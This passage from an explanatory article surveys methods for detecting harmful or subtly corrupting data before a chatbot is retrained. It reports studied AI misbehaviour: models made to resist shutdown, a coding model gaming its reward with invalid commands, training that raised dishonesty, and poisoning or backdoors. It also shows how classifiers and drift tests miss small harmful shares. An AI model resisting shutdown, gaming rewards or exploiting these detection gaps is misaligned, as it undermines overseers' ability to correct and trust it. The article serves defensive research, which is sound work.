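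Not every trait passes from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the values it computes internally while processing a text) to change its behaviour. The instruction to love an animal produced a vector in the teacher, and training on the numbers the teacher generated gave the student a similar one. For four of the 16 animals tested, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either. The amount of data also matters. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples.

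Under these conditions, text that users write themselves is an unlikely carrier, because no copy of the model produced it. Logged replies are a more plausible carrier, because the older version of the chatbot that wrote them often shares its starting weights with the version in training. The older version may also have had a fault or a system prompt whose effects the developer does not want to pass on.

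A two-sample test might still detect such data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers with the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of open models. A test that compared number frequencies could therefore flag the data, but the developer would learn only that some numbers had become more common, with no indication of a link to owls.

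### Persona vectors

To find out which behaviour a batch would change, a developer can look at the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring traits such as sycophancy as directions among these activations. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how such traits affect the writing and marking of short answers, follows their method closely:

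1. Write one system prompt that encourages the trait and another that encourages its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under each prompt.
3. Use another model as a judge, and drop answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended trait.
4. Average the activations for each group of answers.
5. Subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait. The result is the persona vector, v.

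The developer then measures how far the training data would push the model along v. For each example, the untrained model writes its own response y′ to the input x, and the developer compares it with the training response y. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this projection difference:

v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here a(x, y) is the model's activations when it processes input x and response y. Suppose the training responses have an average projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy vector. If the model's own responses average 2.9, the difference is 0.2, and training should change little because the model already writes this way. If its own responses average 0.5, the difference is 2.6, and training should make the model more sycophantic.

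Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a simplified version of the dot product between the pull of the data and the direction of the behaviour. The simplification saves computing time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, an established method that estimates how each example affects the weights. At that speed, 100,000 examples would take about four hours. Leaving out the model's own responses cut the time for 1,000 examples to 57 seconds, but that version also gives high scores to text the model would have written anyway.

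According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the Anthropic study found a strong correlation between how far training had moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. A developer can measure that movement only after training, so the result is mainly evidence that the vectors measure traits. Kowal and colleagues tested predictions made from the data itself. They mixed equal numbers of harmless and flawed examples, ranked them with the projection difference and three other methods, and retrained the model without the highest-scoring ones. This substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting.

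Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a case in which projections onto persona vectors reflected the falsehood in training data but did not predict how much misalignment it would cause. They projected their data onto eight persona vectors before training. In each subject, the projections on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with how wrong the answers were, as did misalignment. But the two ways of presenting the same false fact had similar projections on every trait, although one caused more misalignment than the other.

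Ordinary content filters did worse on the same data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false facts, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A simple word-count classifier could separate the two presentations, so a classifier two-sample test would have detected a difference but could not have shown which set was worse.

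### Manipulating Data Features

With a persona vector, the developer has to define the trait with two opposed prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, need only test questions. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), summarises the data as a vector, adds it to the untrained model, and observes how the answers change. At each layer of the model, they average the activations at the last token of every training example:

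h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then ask the untrained model their test questions, such as which animal is its favourite, and change its activations a at each layer to

a + αh

where α sets the strength of the change. The work of Blank and colleagues suggests why this could imitate training. When they added the vector that a student had learned to an untrained model, the model showed the student's preference.

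Wang and colleagues tested MDF on training sets designed to make a model favour a particular target (pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK). People and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite.

| Target | Before training | After training | MDF's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
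| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o, which judged the meaning of the texts, found nothing in any of the four sets. MDF predicted the right direction for three of them and came close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it predicted only about a seventh of the actual rise. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Training on ordinary data also lowered that preference, to 0.8%, so the drop was probably a side effect of training in general.

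These results may also be better than a developer could achieve in practice, because Wang and colleagues did not fix α in advance. They tried values from 0 to 8 and used "the best result" as the prediction. In two safety tests for which the paper gives results at individual values of α, the reported prediction is the highest result. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so if they also chose the highest result for New York, they could not have predicted a fall. The choice of α makes a large difference. In a test with small samples of the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15–19% with α = 1 but 0–12% with α = 3, because such a large change made the model produce nonsense.

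The method took 449 seconds for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for actual training. However, every example in these sets came from a process designed to produce the bias, and Wang and colleagues left mixtures of biased and normal data to later work. In a retraining batch, a harmful group of texts will usually be a small share of the whole. If that share is e, the average is

h = (1 − e) · h_ordinary + e · h_harmful

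With e at 1%, almost all of the vector comes from ordinary text, and raising α strengthens the ordinary part as much as the harmful part. Subtracting the average for the reference data first might help, but the study did not test this. The projection difference does something similar when it subtracts the model's own responses.

### Language models that read the data

Other models might succeed where GPT-4o failed with the MDF data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked language models whether training a given model on a given data set would increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, by more than harmless training would. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 failures. On a balanced set of questions, leading models that read 100 examples and answered directly did about as well as guessing, with GPT-5.6 Sol right 48.8% of the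 time and Claude Fable 5 right 51.0%.

Dividing the task into parts worked better. One model searches the data for corrupting patterns and writes a report. Another model uses the report to rate how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. A statistical formula then makes a forecast from four numbers: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already shows it. These forecasts were right 69.7% of the time. The formula weighted the highest rating for any failure much more heavily than the rating for the failure in question. That fits emergent misalignment, where training on data with one kind of flaw causes several kinds of bad behaviour.

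Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit was unclear in open conversation.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave readers a different task, which was to work out from a data set's examples which behaviour it would cause. They used automated searches to create 6,575 data sets of about 150 examples each. The sets tended to look ordinary, but each increased one of eight behaviours in a small model. One set consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

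Twenty-one machine-learning researchers made predictions for 64 of these sets, and in 63% of trials they chose a behaviour that the set caused. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets caused several behaviours. The model named the behaviour that the set was designed to cause 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. Its 86% score overstates its skill, because most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the researchers did.

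Across the whole collection, three versions of GPT-5.6 all missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the sets, even when choosing from a list of eight. The rate is probably lower for ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues chose the sets partly for being hard to predict. The side effects were also often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

The models did better here than in the forecasting study partly because the task was easier. It assumed that each set had a side effect, so the models only had to identify it. Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to judge whether there would be any effect, and the failure increased in only about 22% of their test cases. A developer with a new batch of data also has to judge whether there will be an effect.

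### Traits nobody thought to look for

All of these methods require a developer to decide in advance what to look for, by choosing persona vectors, test questions or a list of failures. Ye and colleagues cite a case where this would have been difficult. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data meant to teach business skills and found after release that the data had made the model more dishonest. A check for dishonesty might have caught this, but a developer reviewing business training data would have needed a reason to run one.

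Testing a longer list of traits helps to some extent. Once a developer has stored the activations for a batch, projecting them onto another persona vector takes little compute. With the Bonferroni correction, testing 1,000 traits at an overall significance level of 5% raises the required z only from 1.96 to about 4.06. A real shift can easily reach that threshold in a large batch.

Even a long list of traits can miss some. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, so a developer who knew the teacher's trait could still test for the wrong one. Other traits appear only in certain contexts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe earlier work in which models were misaligned only when a prompt resembled their training data. General test questions would miss this, and an average over a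 whole batch could hide it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require naming traits in advance. It works on preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, provides the starting point. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The method groups related features and sorts the response pairs by subject. For each subject, a two-sample test then checks whether a group of features is more strongly associated with the chosen responses than it is in the rest of the data. A language model describes the strongest results, and a person reads examples to check them.

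The method was tested on Dolci, a widely used public data set, by comparing the predicted changes with those in a model trained on it. Predictions for groups of features across the data set explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The method also found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after training.

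Of these methods, this one comes closest to a two-sample test that also shows what a model will learn. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the correlations on prompts from Dolci itself, whereas emergent misalignment appears on questions unrelated to the training data. The method can find only concepts that the autoencoder has separated, and a small group of examples may not change the model noticeably. Someone also has to recognise that a feature is harmful. If the frequencies of numbers in the data passed on a liking for owls, the strongest features might only describe numbers.

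A developer could also pick out the most unusual texts in a batch with a two-sample test on embeddings, which needs no list of traits, and then apply persona vectors or MDF only to those texts. This would reduce the dilution caused by averaging over the whole batch. It would not help with texts that have ordinary embeddings, possibly including wrong answers about familiar subjects.

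## Deciding whether to train on a flagged batch

Most flagged batches are probably harmless. Suppose one batch in 50 would damage the model, and the tests flag 90% of those batches and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 batches, they flag 18 harmful and 98 harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged batches are harmful. Discarding every flagged batch would remove more than five harmless batches for each harmful one. The training gate therefore needs further checks to separate harmful batches from harmless ones, and other options besides accepting or discarding the whole batch.

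### The checks in order of cost

Google built an early system of this kind for its own products. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that engineers should treat data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm. The system compares every record with a schema, which lists each field's expected type and some loose limits (an age can't be negative, for example). It can also measure how far a field's distribution has moved.

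A gate for a chatbot can begin in the same way and continue with more expensive steps:

| Step | What it can catch that the step before misses |
|---|---|
| Format and range checks | Missing ratings, empty messages, impossible dates |
| Comparison with the reference data | Valid records in unusual proportions |
| Contributor checks | A few accounts whose messages barely affect the whole batch |
| Prediction of behaviour | Ordinary-looking data from ordinary accounts that would still change the model |
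| Trial training on a copy | Effects on the model's error that the prediction got wrong |
| Behaviour tests on the copy | Dishonesty, sycophancy or unsafe answers that leave the error unchanged |
| Release to a few users | Problems that appear only in real conversations |
| Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the damage from whatever got through |

Even the simplest check can affect what a model learns. Cursor's Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples in which such a command was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples brought no negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping them as negative examples. A developer should count the records that each check rejects, since a rise in that number is also a form of drift.

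Comparing a batch with the reference data can also raise too many alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an alert at Meta that went off when the share of records with a value in some field fell by more than 30%. It gave so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Its replacement, GATE, groups related measurements and compares each day with many separate earlier days, so that a Monday is not judged only against a Sunday. On two sets of Instagram data, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 measurements, GATE's precision (the share of alarms that were real) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The Instagram models predicted clicks rather than writing text, but a chatbot developer who tracks several overlapping toxicity scores has the same problem. GATE also needed at least a week of data before its alarms were very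 informative, which would have ruled it out for Tay.

Data checks are still necessary even when developers test the retrained model. Developers often test a new model on examples held back from the same batch. Shankar and colleagues point out that a fault in the batch usually affects those examples too, so the model passes and then performs badly in use. The behaviour tests should therefore use questions from outside the batch.

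### Finding out what changed

When a test flags a batch, a reviewer has to find out why, preferably by first ruling out technical causes, such as a change in how the company logs messages or a new version of the toxicity classifier. The reviewer can then read the 50 or so texts that a trained classifier scores as most likely to be new, along with a random sample of the batch, since the highest-scoring texts may not be typical.

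To see which kinds of text have become more common, the developer clusters the embeddings from both sets and looks for the clusters whose share has grown most. At Meta, an Instagram model had been performing badly for several days, and nobody could find the cause because most of its more than 10,000 measurements looked unusual in some way. Many of the measurements in the most unusual group that GATE identified concerned audio, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

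A language model can also describe the difference in words. The developer gives it random texts from both sets and asks for, say, ten differences, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. Another model then answers the questions for texts that the first model has not seen, because a description can fit accidental features of the sample it came from. Suppose one question is whether the user asks the chatbot to repeat something, and the answer is yes for 4 of 500 reference texts and 30 of 500 new ones. The z-score for this difference is 4.5, well above the 2.81 that the Bonferroni correction requires for ten questions.

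The developer can check whether this explains the whole alarm by removing the matching texts from both sets and repeating the original test. If the two sets still differ, something else has changed.

### What a "no change" result can hide

If the cause is still unclear, the developer can train a copy of the model on the batch and test its behaviour. A result of "no change" is useful only if the developer knows how large a change the test could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) sets out a way to calculate this. Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or turning down power it doesn't need.

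Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. For each of two traits, he wrote 30 questions and had a model reword each one six ways. A separate model judged the replies. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of good replies from a model trained on some harmful answers and the share from one trained only on correct answers.

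He first asked every model the same questions twice. The two sets of replies should differ only by chance, and on self-interest they differed by 0.6 points on average. He then calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

Qwen, which can reason in writing before it answers, drifted by only −1.2 points on self-interest with reasoning switched on and 75% of its training answers harmful. The smallest detectable drift was 3.2 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.1 and a 90% interval from about −3.1 to +0.7. Kaplan reports that any drift lies within 3 points of zero.

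Switching off the reasoning gave a very different picture:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The limit of 3 points was correct for the model as tested, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. In a separate experiment with the same 75% model, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. A developer who lets users shorten or switch off reasoning has to test those settings too.

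Small amounts of harmful data are harder to detect. When 25% of the data was harmful and reasoning was off, the smallest detectable drift was 8 points, so the test could not reliably detect the 4.7-point drift. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 1-point drift would take about 1,900 questions instead of 30. If only 1% of a batch is harmful, a behaviour test of ordinary size will probably find nothing, and the developer has to rely on the contributor checks.

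The comparison also needs a control, because training on harmless data can change a model. After training only on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31. Kaplan recommends training two copies with the same settings and the same amount of data, one with the suspicious data and one without it, and testing both on the same server alongside the original model. He also reports each trait separately. In a preliminary run, the average over seven traits showed no clear change, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

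The study covers only two small models, usually with one training run for each share of harmful data, and Kaplan chose the limits for what counted as "no change" after the experiments. The method is more widely useful than the figures.

### Choosing a response

Suppose a batch contains 57,000 ordinary messages, with no more than 20 from any user, and 3,000 harmful ones from 30 accounts that sent 100 each. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. For simplicity, assume the original data contains no harmful messages.

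| Response | Harmful messages left | Share of training data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 3,000 | 5% | The model learns from all the harmful messages |
| Mix in 60,000 original messages | 3,000 | 2.5% | The model adapts to new users more slowly |
| Cap each account at 20 messages | 600 | 1% | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Remove what the classifier flags | 300 | 0.6% | 2,850 ordinary messages are lost |
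| Apply the cap, then the classifier | 60 | 0.1% | The same ordinary messages are lost |
| Hold the batch | 0 | 0% | The model learns nothing new |

Mixing in an equal amount of original data halves the harmful share but leaves the number of harmful messages unchanged. This gives little protection against a backdoor if the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned texts, as Souly and colleagues found. It may help more against a general change in tone. Kaplan's experiments can't show whether it does, because every training set had 6,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose with their share.

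Removing part of a batch can distort the rest, even when the filter makes no mistakes. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, small models were trained only on customer-service conversations in which they had actually completed the task. About three-quarters of these conversations concerned airlines, where the models succeeded most often. After 30 days, the larger model's score on telecom tasks, which were not in the training conversations, had fallen from 32% to 10%. Its airline score had risen from 28% to 35%, a change within the noise. A developer who removes messages should compare the remaining ones with the reference data again.

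The right response usually depends on why the batch differs. The developer should repair the data if logging failed, or cap the number of examples from each account if a few busy accounts dominate the batch. If the batch differs because the chatbot has become popular in another country, the developer should normally train on it, perhaps with some original data to preserve older skills.

### Learning from part of a message

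Filters can also work within a single message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present a method called SLIFT, in which a model splits each piece of user feedback into parts and sorts them into three groups:

- **Fix:** something that every correct answer to the original request needs, such as a factual correction.
- **Spec:** a preference that suits this request but not all requests, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
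- **Null:** anything that gives no clear direction, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

SLIFT changes the model's default behaviour only in response to fixes. A second set of added weights learns from the preferences. This second set takes each new request and the model's draft answer as input, then either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a change.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as preferences and 38% as null. With the larger Ministral3-14B, training on such conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 63.8 to 66.4. The score reached only 64.6 when Li and colleagues put both fixes and preferences into the default behaviour.

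These gains are modest, and the study measured answer quality without testing hostile users. It also shows why results from simulated users can be too optimistic. Of the first pieces of feedback, 97% of the simulated ones contained all the information needed for a correction, compared with only 50% of the real ones.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing a good batch leaves users with an older model. Shankar and colleagues describe the same dilemma at Meta, where blocking too often leaves stale models in use and blocking too seldom lets broken ones through. The harm from refusing a batch depends on what has changed. In the LENS study, models trained on older messages lost far less often than models trained on a different group of users. Holding a batch for a week may therefore do little harm, while repeatedly rejecting a new group's messages could leave those users with a noticeably worse chatbot.

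The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the flagged batch is harmful, H the damage from training on a harmful batch, and S the cost of refusing a good one. Refusing is better if

p · H > (1 − p) · S

With the figures at the start of this section, p is 18/116, so refusing is better only if H is more than 5.4 times S. Reading the texts can raise or lower p a lot, and a fast rollback reduces H. The developer can rarely measure H or S exactly, but a rough estimate may be enough to decide.

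Waiting also makes some data less useful. As with Tab, Composer's updates work best on replies from the current version, and training on older replies is more likely to push a behaviour too far. With a new version every five hours, a batch held for a day comes from a model about five versions old.

A very strict filter may also harm the model. Kongsilp's most careful filter accepted a simulated shopper's reaction only if it gave a clear verdict on the purchase. After two weeks, four of the five models trained with it scored 53 to 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models with the true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline,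 but other models in the study kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. To test this explanation, Kongsilp suggests limiting a model with the true outcomes to two lessons a day.

### Release and rollback

A model that passes its behaviour tests can go to a small share of users first. In Cursor's comparison for Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Detecting differences this small takes many users. If those are relative changes and 5% of conversations normally include a dissatisfied follow-up, each group needs about 300,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A small release may also miss rare harms, and users can like a version that is worse for them, as the GPT-4o update showed.

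To roll back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the developer needs the earlier weights and a record of which batches trained each version. The developer also has to remove the harmful batch from the training data, or the next update will train on it again. Later batches need checking too, because they may contain conversations with a faulty model. A developer who retrains every five hours and finds a fault after two days may have trained nine more versions on such conversations.

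In Kongsilp's experiments, which had no rollback, seven of the 20 shopping models that learned from users' reactions trained on a failed attempt on the first night. Six of those seven ended the two weeks with scores of 0 to 3. The worst of them then failed at almost everything, so they had little except failures to learn from, and one remained at zero for all 60 days.

### What the rules require

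Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any feedback loops. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not prescribe a test or threshold. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary chatbot like Tay would not usually count as high-risk.

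The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers retraining in its guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. The FDA asks for details of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release updates, and a training gate requires much the same decisions. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may need a new submission.

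Article 43 of the EU AI Act has a similar arrangement. If a provider specifies in its first assessment how a high-risk system may change as it learns, those changes do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment. Under both sets of rules, a developer benefits from deciding before release which changes are acceptable and how to test for them.
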